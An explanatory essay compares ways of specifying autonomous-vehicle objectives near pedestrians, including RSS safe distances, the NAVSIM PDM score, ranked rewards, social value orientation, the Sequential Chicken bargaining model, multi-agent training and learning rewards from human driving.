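Some engineers prefer proofs because of statistics like these. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the public will probably expect machines to be a thousand times safer. A developer would need about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate that level of safety, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The researchers,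 who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose instead to prove from stated assumptions that a car never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

The basic rule sets a minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*₁ρ² + (*v* + *a*₁ρ)²/(2*a*₂) − *u*²/(2*a*₃),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ the car's response time. The formula covers a bad case. The vehicle ahead brakes at *a*₃, the hardest braking the model assumes, while the car behind accelerates at *a*₁ throughout its response time and then brakes at only *a*₂.

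The car may drive freely while the gap is larger than *d*. Once the gap is smaller, the car has one response time to react and must then brake at *a*₂ or harder until the distance is safe again. The proof is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes too small, the required braking restores a safe distance without a collision. The 2023 paper *Slow Down, Move Over* independently proved that cars following the rule along a lane do not collide, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems. Both proofs fail if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than *a*₃.

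Someone crossing the road isn't moving along it, so the last term is zero. If the car in the running example has a speed of 10 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the distance is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1, or about 20 m. With an assumed braking of 7 m/s², it falls to about 14 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same ideas to pedestrians, with different parameters and a rule for whether the person's route or the car's has priority. They assume that somebody standing in a residential street may set off in any direction. With a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person needs a margin of 0.5 m. For somebody running at 10 km/h they give roughly 15 m, but the same formula and parameters give about 5 m.

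Under RSS, the outcome at the crossing depends mostly on who has priority. If the pedestrian has it, the car must always be able to stop before reaching their path, so at 10 m/s it has to respond when it is about 20 m away. If the pedestrian faces a red light, the car has priority and may drive past at normal speed, assuming they will stay on the pavement. If they step out when the car is 30 m away, it still has to brake, because RSS requires it to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. But the car does not have to slow down beforehand, and if they step out when it is 10 m away and it hits them, it is not responsible.

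RSS therefore ranks not causing accidents first, which is a narrower aim than not hitting people. Censi and colleagues set the same priority in a rulebook, where avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. Under either scheme, a pedestrian who makes a mistake gets less protection than one who follows the rules.

### Scores that drop to zero

Benchmarks often use multiplication to put safety first. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which a driving system plans a four-second path from a real recorded scene and receives a Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score for it. Developers also use the score in training. For example, the system in *iPad* (2025) computes it for candidate paths while the network learns.

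The current version is the extended PDM score of Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. *Latent-WAM* (2026) writes it out as

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16.

The four multipliers stand for no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The terms in the bracket are progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort tests (HC and EC). Each lies between 0 and 1. The original version had only the first two multipliers and used (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12, with a single comfort term C.

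A multiplier of zero makes the whole score zero, whereas the terms in the bracket "allow compromise" (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). Hitting a pedestrian at fault sets the collision multiplier, NC, to 0. Hitting an object such as a bollard sets it to 0.5 (*CodeWAM*, 2026). But every at-fault collision with a person scores the same zero, so the score doesn't reward a car for slowing down before an impact it can't avoid.

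According to *FlowR2A* (2026), "at-fault" collisions are frontal collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and side collisions while the car is straddling lanes or off the drivable area. NC therefore does not penalize a car that is keeping to its lane when a pedestrian walks into its side.

The time-to-collision term is pass or fail. It drops to 0 if, at any moment in the four seconds, the car is less than 1 s from a collision at constant speed and direction. Someone standing still at the kerb can't trigger it. Suppose the person in the example waits at the kerb throughout, and compare two paths:

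- **Driving past.** The car holds 10 m/s and covers 40 m, passing 1 m from the person. If the benchmark's reference planner would also cover 40 m, progress is 1 and every other term is 1, so the score is 1.
- **Yielding.** The car brakes smoothly at 2 m/s² and covers 24 m. Progress is 24/40, or 0.6, and the score is (3 + 5 + 6)/16, or 0.88. Under the original formula it is 0.83.

A car scores higher for driving past than for waiting if it passes the time-to-collision test. Standing still for all four seconds would score 0.69, the same as driving through at full speed and failing that test. However, the penalty for waiting depends on the reference planner. If that planner also stops and covers less than 5 m, the benchmark doesn't count slow progress against the car.

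No version of the score includes a term for yielding at crossings. The extended score covers traffic lights but not unsignalled crossings. Cao and colleagues let the other vehicles react to the car, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian carries on even when the car would have frightened a real person back onto the kerb.

*PlanWAM* (2026) describes another exemption in the extended score, which gives the tested car full marks on any term that the recorded human driver failed. Cao and colleagues added this so that cars don't lose points for justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. A car also loses no points for driving too close to somebody if the human driver did the same.

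*NAVSIM* also reports dropping scenes in which holding speed and direction scored above 0.8, which removes the example scene from the standard training and test sets. The filter stops the benchmark from rewarding the car for driving past, but it also removes a scene that could have taught the car to yield. Since users can add terms to the score, a multiplier for yielding would be a natural remedy.

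The multiplication is also less strict than it looks, because training maximizes the car's average score. Suppose the person might step out, and driving past has a probability *p* of ending in a collision. Driving past then scores 1 − *p* on average, while yielding scores a certain 0.88. Driving past scores better whenever *p* is below 12.5%, or about 17% under the original formula. A collision can never lower a scene's score by more than one point, so over many scenes multiplying by zero works like a rather small collision penalty.

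### A hierarchy made of weights

The team that reviewed published driving rewards in 2024 has since built one of its own. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, arranged their objectives in levels inspired by rulebooks:

| Level | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Collision, leaving the road, reaching the goal | 50 |
| 0 | Traffic rules | 1 |
| 1 | Progress, and the risk of a collision | 1 each |
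| 2 | Desired speed, staying near the lane centre | 0.25 |
| 3 | Comfort | 0.06 |

When a terminal event ends the drive, the car receives only that event's reward for that step. At every other step, it receives a weighted sum of the remaining levels, with the weights set by rank, so enough progress can still make up for some risk. Rulebooks usually put progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car trained that way may learn never to move.

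The main novelty is the risk term, which surrounds other vehicles and obstacles with an elliptical field. The penalty is close to 1 at contact and falls to about 0.06 at the desired clearance, and only the most dangerous neighbour counts at any moment. Half of the term uses fixed clearances, and the other half uses clearances adapted from RSS that grow with speed. For a stationary obstacle, the RSS-based clearance is about 5.7 m at 4 m/s. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second half uses time to collision and starts when that time falls below 7 s.

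Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars on unsignalled junctions in CARLA and tested them on three junctions they had not seen. For comparison, they trained other cars with the same reward minus the risk term:

| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Leaving the road, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% and 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% and 8.9% |
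| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% and 12.8% |

The reported average cut in collision rates compared with baseline rewards is 21%. This matches the table's average difference in percentage points, and the relative cut is about 40%. But the best car crashed in at least one drive in five or so, and it left the road far more often. That would be a poor trade near pedestrians, who are mostly standing beside the road.

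The experiment is better evidence for penalizing risk than for ranking, because all the cars used the same weighting scheme. It also provides little evidence about crossings, because the scenes contained vehicles and static obstacles but no pedestrians, and Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately left out yielding at crosswalks.

### The tolerance objection

The main objection to ranking safety first is that the car might never move. Any movement near a person carries some risk, so if safety comes first without qualification, the car must prefer even a tiny reduction in that risk to any amount of progress. Progress would matter only when two options were equally safe, which hardly ever happens, so the car would crawl or stay parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that, in their own model, ruling out every situation that might lead to an accident "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

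Every workable version therefore treats some risk as acceptable. Deshpande and colleagues do so explicitly with τ. RSS relies on assumed values for braking and response times, and on the assumption that a pedestrian facing a red light will wait. The PDM score ignores any situation more than 1 s from a collision. A rulebook planner needs some probability of harm below which it treats two actions as equally safe.

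Choosing that level brings back the trade-off between safety and progress, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge about their own parameters. If the car assumes that vehicles ahead can brake extremely hard, its safety proof covers more cases, but it has to keep such long distances that traffic no longer flows normally. A designer who relaxes the assumption accepts some risk in return for progress, just as someone who lowers a collision weight does.

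A tolerance also makes the exchange rate between safety and time change abruptly at the limit. Suppose the car may accept a collision risk of up to 0.1% at each encounter. It would then take a risk of 0.09% to save one second but refuse a risk of 0.11% to save ten minutes. A weighted sum avoids this because it uses a single exchange rate. Once the risk is below the limit, a strict ranking with a tolerance gives the car no reason to reduce it further, even when doing so would add almost no delay.

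Defenders of ranking can accept that a trade-off exists and still care about who makes it and when. With a tolerance, regulators can set the limit on risk once, in public, and the car can't raise it when its passengers are late. Under a weighted sum, adding two units of discomfort to the penalty for yielding raised the acceptable collision risk from 0.6% to 0.8%. Under a ranking with a fixed limit, the same change affects only the choice among actions that meet it. Engineers can then adjust comfort and speed without checking each time whether they have put pedestrians in more danger.

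A limit stated in physical terms is also easier to examine than a reward weight. An inspector can measure whether a car brakes at 4 m/s² and responds within half a second, and can question whether a pedestrian might accelerate at more than 2 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other road users.

This reply works for RSS and for a rulebook with a fixed limit, but not for the PDM score as a training reward, where the acceptable risk depends on how much progress the car would lose by yielding. It doesn't fully work for a percentage tolerance such as τ either, because the amount of safety the car may give up varies with the safest value available.

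Designers can soften the jump at the limit, but not remove it, by setting a hard limit on serious risk and including the risk below that limit in a weighted sum with delay and comfort. The car would then slow down for a person at the kerb when doing so adds little delay or discomfort, even if driving past were within the limit. Designers would still have to choose a number for the limit and a weight for the risk below it.

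## The case for counting the pedestrian's own choices and interests

A person waiting at the kerb watches the car, and is more likely to cross if it slows down and more likely to wait if it speeds up. A weighted sum and a priority ordering both tend to treat the chance that the person steps out as independent of what the car does. Because pedestrians do react to the car, a reward based on collisions, progress and comfort can give the car a high score for intimidating people. Speeding up towards someone who is hesitating saves time, and if it keeps them on the kerb, it also avoids a collision.

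Such a reward also leaves out what the pedestrian wants. Someone may stand at the kerb for a minute while cars drive past, and the wait doesn't lower any car's reward. Some researchers conclude that a reward which treats people as moving obstacles has the wrong form, whatever its weights. One remedy is to add the pedestrian's interests to the car's reward. Another is to reward the car only for its own outcomes and have it bargain with the pedestrian over who goes first.

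### Adding the pedestrian's interests to the reward

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how much someone values other people's welfare relative to their own, and they express it as an angle. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, built this angle into the reward of a simulated car:

*r* = cos φ × *C* + sin φ × *P*,

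where *C* is the car's own reward, *P* is the pedestrian's and φ is the angle. At 0° the car is entirely selfish, at 45° it gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90° only the pedestrian's reward counts.

The car's reward is −100 for a collision, 40 for reaching the end of the road and −4 to discourage delay. The pedestrian's reward is proportional to how fast the person moves towards the far side. It counts only while the person wants to cross and is still ahead of the car. It also shrinks towards zero as the gap between the car and the person closes, because a car that stops right next to someone may make them feel unsafe.

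A car can keep the simulated pedestrian from crossing by going faster. At each moment, the program compares the time until the car arrives with the time the pedestrian needs to cross, and converts the difference into a "motivation" between 0 and 1. With the published settings, a car 25 m away at a steady 10 m/s produces a motivation of about 0.66 in someone crossing a 3 m lane. At 13 m/s the motivation is 0.25, and below 0.3 the pedestrian stops heading for the far side.

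Crosato and colleagues trained policies at 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° on a straight road with one pedestrian. In their example drives, the selfish car (0°) sped up to keep the person from crossing, while the 80° car slowed early to let them start. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle. The team then ran 1,000 test drives with a pedestrian who reacted to the car and 1,000 with one who crossed regardless. No car hit anyone, and even the selfish car stopped for a pedestrian who ignored it, so in these tests the angle mostly determined who had to wait.

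An earlier study by the same group, *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, shows that the car's behaviour doesn't change evenly with the angle. Crosato, Wei and colleagues trained nine policies at angles 10° apart, which they describe as ranging from reckless to extremely prudent. Below about 30°, the car kept taking the lane before the pedestrian could start. At 50° it hesitated, which made the pedestrian hesitate, and neither committed to going first. At high angles, the car also slowed down for people who weren't crossing. A partly considerate car may be harder for pedestrians to deal with than a selfish one because they can't tell what it will do.

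The 2022 reward has a flaw that its tests did not expose. The collision penalty is part of the car's own reward, so it shrinks as the car becomes more considerate:

| Angle | Weight on the car's reward | Weight on the pedestrian's reward | Collision penalty after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | 94 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.64 | 77 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 50 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 17 |

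At 90° the car would get no penalty for hitting someone and would lose only the reward for the rest of that person's crossing. Since the pedestrian suffers most of the harm in a collision, the penalty belongs in the pedestrian's half of the reward, or outside the mix as a fixed limit on risk.

The pedestrian's reward also only roughly measures what pedestrians want. Speed added up over a crossing gives distance, so before discounting, the car gets the same reward whether a person crosses at once or waits 20 seconds first. It gets no reward when someone crosses just behind it, although many people would be happy to cross there.

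A reward that counts the pedestrian's time leads to less stopping than one might expect. In the running example, a car travelling at 10 m/s is 30 m from the crossing. Stopping for the person at the kerb delays the car by about 8 s, while driving past makes the person wait a little over 3 s. If a second is worth the same to both and nothing else matters, the car should drive past rather than stop. But it can also slow down at 1.25 m/s², gently enough for its passengers, and reach the crossing after 4 s instead of 3. A person who sets off straight away is out of its path almost 2 s before it arrives. Including the time it needs to regain speed, the car loses about 2 s and saves the person a wait of 3 s. A reward that covers only collisions and progress gives the car no reason to slow down in this way. Slowing down works only if the person understands that the car is letting them cross and does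 so, and the car must still be able to stop if they set off late.

Supporters of a single weighted score can accept nearly all of this. Social value orientation is a weighted sum in which one unit of the pedestrian's reward is worth tan φ units of the car's, or about 5.7 at φ = 80°. Designers could add a term for the pedestrian's delay to any of the rewards in common use, and could predict how the person will react before choosing a speed. The remaining difference is that this approach requires designers to state how much a second of a pedestrian's time is worth compared with a second of a passenger's, a value that most published rewards implicitly set to zero.

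### Bargaining over who goes first

Pedestrians may take advantage of a car that is considerate towards them. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, start from the freezing robot problem, in which a vehicle that yields to everyone gets stuck. They argue that if a vehicle always stops for people in its path, pedestrians soon learn that they can push in front of it at any time. They propose that the car should sometimes refuse to yield, as human drivers do.

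Their model, Sequential Chicken, extends the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A single round is enough to show the principle. The car and the pedestrian each choose, at the same moment, whether to yield or to insist on going first. Yielding costs 1 s, and a crash costs each side as much as *U* seconds of delay:

| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian insists |
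|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | Each loses 1 s | Car loses 1 s |
| **Car insists** | Pedestrian loses 1 s | Each loses *U* seconds |

Suppose the pedestrian insists with probability *q*. The car loses 1 s if it yields and *qU* seconds on average if it insists. If *qU* is below 1, the car does better to insist every time, and if it is above 1, the car does better to yield every time. The car is willing to mix the two only when

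*qU* = 1, or *q* = 1/*U*.

The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, each insists with probability 1/*U*. If a crash is as bad as 100 s of delay, each side insists in 1% of conflicts, and both insist in one conflict out of 10,000. The formula is the same as the earlier threshold for a car choosing between yielding and driving on, which was the penalty for yielding divided by the penalty for a collision. But the risk now comes from the pedestrian's choice, which responds to the car's policy.

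The threat doesn't save the car any time in this round. The car loses 1 s on average whether it yields or insists, the same as if it always yielded to a pedestrian who always insists. The pedestrian also loses 1 s on average, but would lose nothing against a car that always yields. A convention that the car always yields is also an equilibrium of this round, with a lower total loss and no crashes. If bargaining helps the car, it must do so over many encounters, by giving pedestrians less reason to start conflicts.

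Sequential Chicken turns the single round into a series. The model divides the two paths into boxes, and on each turn each side moves one box (slow) or two (fast). Neither can stop or swerve, and they communicate only through their speed. If both end up in the boxes where the paths meet, each loses *U*. The program works backwards from that point, solving each turn as a small game of Chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions that could follow. The chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the two sides approach. Once one side yields and the other doesn't, the contest is over and both proceed at full speed.

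### The 2026 experiment

Soni and Fox tested the model on a real, small self-driving car that carries one passenger. For safety, they limited it to 0.2 m/s and set its "slow" speed to 0.1 m/s. In the test, 27 people each crossed in front of the car 20 times. The researchers told them to take small steps and put one foot in every floor tile, to slow them by a similar proportion. The car chose its speed every half second, using a crash penalty of 100 s.

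An experimenter rode in the vehicle and held down a switch that cut the power when released. The participants knew that the experimenter would stop the vehicle if they were at risk, and that they would then count as "dead" and fail that crossing. For the next crossing, the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point if the pedestrian had gone first, and further away if the vehicle had.

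The recordings contained 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided at their current speeds. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The adjusted starting positions pushed the results towards an even split, so these percentages are weak evidence of how assertive people are. In 26% of the conflict states, the pedestrian slowed down immediately.

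Between 4 m and 1 m from the collision point, the model matched how people became more likely to yield as they got closer. Within 1 m, it predicted that they would yield about half the time, but nearly all of them did. The vehicle hit nobody, but the experimenter made three emergency stops. The people involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop.

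The best-fitting crash cost was only 3 s. Taken literally in the single-round formula, this means people would insist one time in three and accept a one-in-three chance of a crash to save a second. Soni and Fox expect a figure in the millions of seconds for real traffic. They suggest the fitted value was low because people knew the vehicle could hardly hurt them and trusted the operator to stop it. The model also counts a pedestrian and vehicle being in the same box as a crash, even if they never touch, so the 3 s may partly reflect the discomfort of a close pass.

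The experiment shows that people's speed choices around a slow vehicle roughly follow the pattern of a bargaining game, although Soni and Fox accept that other models might fit the data better. Because the setting was slow and protected, the experiment can't show how people would respond to a threat that could injure them. At 10 m/s, the same vehicle would have 2,500 times as much kinetic energy as it did in the experiment. The experiment also didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so it doesn't show that pedestrians exploit such a vehicle, or that occasionally refusing to yield gets a vehicle through a crowd faster.

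### The objection to a deliberate threat

Many people would object to a car that deliberately keeps some chance of not yielding, whether or not the law allows it. Every moving car imposes some risk, but under a weighted-sum reward that risk is a by-product of getting somewhere. In Sequential Chicken, the car relies on the danger to give the pedestrian a reason to back down. Small children and people looking at their phones can't respond to that threat, and a car that decides at random whether to yield will sometimes not yield to them.

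If a car insists often enough for pedestrians to learn from experience that it doesn't always yield, it insists often enough to hurt someone. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 s, a fleet that met a million single-round conflicts a year would have about 100 in which both sides insist. If it counts as a loss of a million seconds, the car would insist in only one conflict out of a million. Crashes would then be extremely rare, but no pedestrian would meet such a car often enough to discover that it doesn't always yield.

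Unequal stakes raise a further problem. Soni and Fox report that in an extended version of the model, a stronger player such as a car becomes less likely to yield to a weaker one. In the single round, by contrast, each side insists with probability 1 divided by the other side's crash cost, so a car insists less often when the other side has more to lose. If the extended model is right, a car that followed it would yield less often to the most fragile people.

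Soni and Fox suggest that, instead of relying on the threat of collision, a car could impose a much smaller penalty far more often by invading a pedestrian's personal space without touching them. They would like future models to have graded penalties for closeness and a separate, larger penalty for a crash. In the single round, if a close pass feels as bad as a 3 s delay, the car would have to insist in a third of conflicts for the threat to work.

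The bargaining proposal would have the car use uncomfortable closeness to pedestrians as a tool. That might be tolerable for a delivery robot at walking pace, but a car passing at 10 m/s can't come uncomfortably close without also coming close to hitting someone. Frightening people is also a harm in itself, and a reward that counts the pedestrian's interests ought to penalise it. Crosato and colleagues, by contrast, reduce the car's reward when it gets too close to a pedestrian.

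### Training the car and the pedestrian together

Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of interaction without anyone solving a game by hand. In *multi-agent* training, the car and the pedestrian learn together, each with its own reward, so the best policy for each depends on what the other has learned so far.

The simulation of a Leeds zebra crossing by Wang and colleagues works this way. Its driver loses 30 points for not yielding and 0.5 points for each second of delay, so before discounting, failing to yield is as bad as

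30/0.5 = 60 s of delay.

A driver with this reward would wait up to a minute to avoid the 30-point penalty. The reward doesn't include the pedestrian's delay. The penalty stands in for it, and is the same whether the pedestrian would have waited two seconds or twenty.

Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the model with 34 real encounters at the crossing. When the simulated people could change speed instantly and without effort, pedestrians crossed quickly and always went first, and drivers hardly slowed down. When the model included the effort of walking and a delay in the driver's acceleration, the car sometimes went first, but drivers often braked early and sharply to avoid the penalty. Adding imperfect vision made the braking gentler. The simulated paths were on average 2.9 m from the real ones with both kinds of limit, and 5.2 m with neither.

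Even this version usually let the pedestrian go first when the real car had gone first. A 60 s penalty may overstate how much Leeds drivers care about giving way. Wang and colleagues set the penalty for delay by hand. They also tried fitting it to the data, but that made training much slower and less stable. In any case, a developer might want an automated car to yield more reliably than human drivers do.

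Multi-agent training can also produce pedestrians who exploit the car. In *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the car and the pedestrian both learned at an unmarked crossing, and the researchers added increasing errors to what the pedestrian perceived. The median collision rate rose to 0.125% when the typical error was 30%, then fell at 40% and above. At those higher error levels, the pedestrian had learned to cross recklessly and rely on the car to react, which made the pedestrian easier for the car to predict. This result supports the worry behind the freezing robot problem, but only for a pedestrian who loses no more from a collision than the car does, since both had the same penalty of 10.

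### Results depend on the simulated pedestrian

The behavior a car learns depends on how the simulated pedestrian reacts. When Crosato and colleagues first trained their cars with the pedestrian described above, every car became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. The pedestrian was so cautious that it rarely crossed in front of the car, so the car never discovered the formula's reward for letting the pedestrian cross. The researchers had to spend the first half of the training on a reckless pedestrian who always crossed, and then switch to the cautious one.

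Some simulated pedestrians also weigh a collision far more lightly against delay than real people probably would. On the stated penalties alone, a collision is as bad as 80 s of delay for the pedestrian at the Leeds crossing and 100 s for the one at the unmarked crossing. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds for real people. Training with pedestrians who take such risks may prepare a car for sudden crossings, but their behavior is a poor guide to what ordinary people will do when a car offers to let them go first.

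*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic simulated pedestrian, trained for use in CARLA. It notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, misjudges their distance and reconsiders every 0.3 s. It can stop, walk, run or step back, and each change of movement takes effect about a third of a second later. The reward is 40 for reaching the other side and −120 for being hit, with a penalty of 0.2 for each second. A collision therefore carries the same penalty as 600 s of delay. Coming within 3 m of a vehicle is penalised by another 3 points, equivalent to 15 s of delay, which roughly represents the personal space that Soni and Fox describe.

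Wang, Ebel and colleagues checked the model against ten findings about human pedestrians. Its simulated pedestrians hesitate more in dense traffic, accept smaller gaps after a long wait and sometimes turn back halfway. They also set off earlier when a car stops 8 m before the crossing instead of 4 m, as people did in a controlled experiment. Stopping further back can therefore be considerate, because it can get both the car and the pedestrian moving sooner. Another of the ten findings is that when two vehicles are the same number of seconds away, people are more willing to step out in front of the faster one. The motivation formula of Crosato and colleagues has no such effect, so a car trained on it would not learn to expect this mistake.

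For most of the ten behaviours, Wang, Ebel and colleagues checked whether the model changed in the same direction as people do. Where they had human data for comparison, the curves had similar shapes but different timing. Vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Even the lower rate is far above anything on real streets, partly because the traffic was set not to yield to pedestrians. The model also covers only single pedestrians at marked crossings. It can be used to test whether a car copes with hesitation and retreat, but not to estimate reliably how often that car would hit someone.

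Pedestrians may also treat automated cars differently from other cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used dangerous encounters from Argoverse 2, a set of traffic recordings from six American cities. They trained one pedestrian model on encounters with the self-driving car that made the recordings and another on encounters with human-driven vehicles. People reacted faster to the self-driving car, and the model trained on encounters with it crossed more slowly, yielded more often and had fewer conflicts than the other model.

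This is the opposite of what the freezing robot problem predicts, but the comparison has limits. The self-driving vehicle carried conspicuous sensors and may have driven differently from the vehicles around it, so people could have been responding to how it drove as much as to the fact that it was self-driving. Pu and colleagues also calculated the conflict and yielding rates from simulated encounters. The recordings date from a time when few pedestrians had much experience with such cars. Pedestrians may have become bolder since learning that these cars nearly always stop, in which case a reward tuned to the older recordings would be based on too much caution.

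## The case for learning the objective from people

Rewards written by hand often contain mistakes. The reward by Chae and colleagues favours late, hard stops, and the one by Crosato and colleagues lowers the collision penalty as the car becomes more considerate. Some researchers conclude that good conduct near pedestrians is too subtle to write down, and that the car should learn it from people.

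Drivers and pedestrians respond to cues that a designer might leave out. *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of real encounters to estimate which cues mattered to each side. At designated crossings, such as zebra crossings, the important ones included pauses by the pedestrian, changes in acceleration and time gaps. Where people crossed elsewhere, distance and eye contact mattered more. None of the rewards described so far has a term for eye contact, and a designer who added one would have to work out how its weight should vary by location.

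Developers can learn an objective by inferring a reward from recorded driving, by training a model to imitate that driving and then correcting the model with a simple reward, or by asking people to rate possible paths.

### Recovering the weights from recorded encounters

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. A common version has four steps:

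1. Record what people did in many encounters.
2. Choose features that may have mattered to them, such as delay, braking and distance to the pedestrian.
3. Assume that the cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and that people take low-cost paths more often.
4. Adjust the weights until the recorded paths are as probable as possible compared with the alternatives.

*Towards a Fatality-Aware Benchmark of Probabilistic Reaction Prediction* (2018) expresses the third step as

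*P*(*q*) ∝ e^(−*C*(*q*)), with *C*(*q*) = θ₁*f*₁(*q*) + θ₂*f*₂(*q*) + …,

where *q* is a path, *P*(*q*) its probability, *C*(*q*) its cost, the *f*s its features and the θs their weights.

A small invented example shows how the weights come out. Suppose drivers either yield to someone waiting or drive past. Each second of delay costs *a*, and driving past costs *b*. If yielding takes 8 s, the formula gives

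*P*(yield)/*P*(drive past) = e^(*b* − 8*a*).

If 80% of drivers yield, the ratio is 4, so *b* − 8*a* = 1.39. At another crossing, where yielding takes only 4 s, 90% yield, so *b* − 4*a* = 2.20. Solving the two equations gives *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 3.0. These drivers treat driving past a waiting person as about as bad as 15 s of delay. The result is still a weighted sum, with an exchange rate estimated from drivers' behaviour instead of chosen by a designer.

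In *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis applied this method to a car meeting a pedestrian at the kerb. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset tried to cross at an unmarked spot while a simulated car approached, driven either by a human or by an automated driving function. The researchers sorted each moment into one of seven states by time to collision, from under 0.5 s to over 4 s, and the car's actions into five types, from harsh braking to harsh acceleration. The algorithm inferred a reward for each state, and these rewards rise with time to collision.

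A designer could have guessed this result. Time to collision was the only feature describing the state, so the result can't show the trade-off between safety and delay. Orfanou and colleagues also treated an encounter as over once the car slowed below 4.32 km/h, because time to collision is then undefined. The recovered reward therefore gives no guidance on how long a car should wait for someone to cross. The cars averaged only about 8 km/h, and when the automated function was driving, the method recovered its programmers' choices instead of a human driver's. Orfanou and colleagues had not yet tested whether a car trained on these rewards would drive like the recorded cars.

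Nasernejad (2021), in *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, used video of near misses at a congested intersection in Shanghai. One model recovered a reward for the pedestrian alone. A second recovered rewards for the pedestrian and vehicle together, by training a network to distinguish recorded movements from simulated ones and converting its output into a reward. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023) describes similar work, with inputs that include the distances between vehicle and pedestrian along and across the road and their differences in heading and speed.

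According to Nasernejad, the models predicted swerves and changes of speed with high accuracy, and the highly nonlinear form of the joint reward helped it capture complex behaviour. But nobody can tell from such a reward how much of a gain in one goal offsets a loss in another. Inverse reinforcement learning produces inspectable weights only when the designers keep the formula simple.

### Copying drivers and correcting the copy

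Imitation learning does not need a reward. It trains a network to assign the highest possible probability to the action the driver took in each recorded situation. This works well in situations that the recordings cover thoroughly.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) explains why copying alone fails in rare and dangerous situations. A small error can take the car somewhere no recorded driver went, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error. Plain imitation also gives the car no explicit information that collisions are bad. Suppose a driver passed 1 m from a person. Paths that pass at 0.5 m and 1.5 m are equally far from the recorded path, so a measure based on that distance rates them as equally good copies.

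The researchers, most of them at Waymo, trained a policy to maximize

expected return + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded actions),

where λ sets the weight on imitation. Because imitation taught the car ordinary driving, the reward only had to cover safety. Its collision term is

min(*d* − 1, 0),

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The term is 0 at 1 m or more and falls to −1 at contact. A second term penalizes driving off the road or within 1 m of its edge.

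The study used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely an internal Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss when driving each segment in simulation. All methods did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments, and the results below come from that training. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is measured relative to the recorded driver.

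| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments it had no such advantage, and it made less progress. The correction therefore helped where examples were scarce. In further tests, adding a small reward for progress restored much of the lost progress without making the car much less safe.

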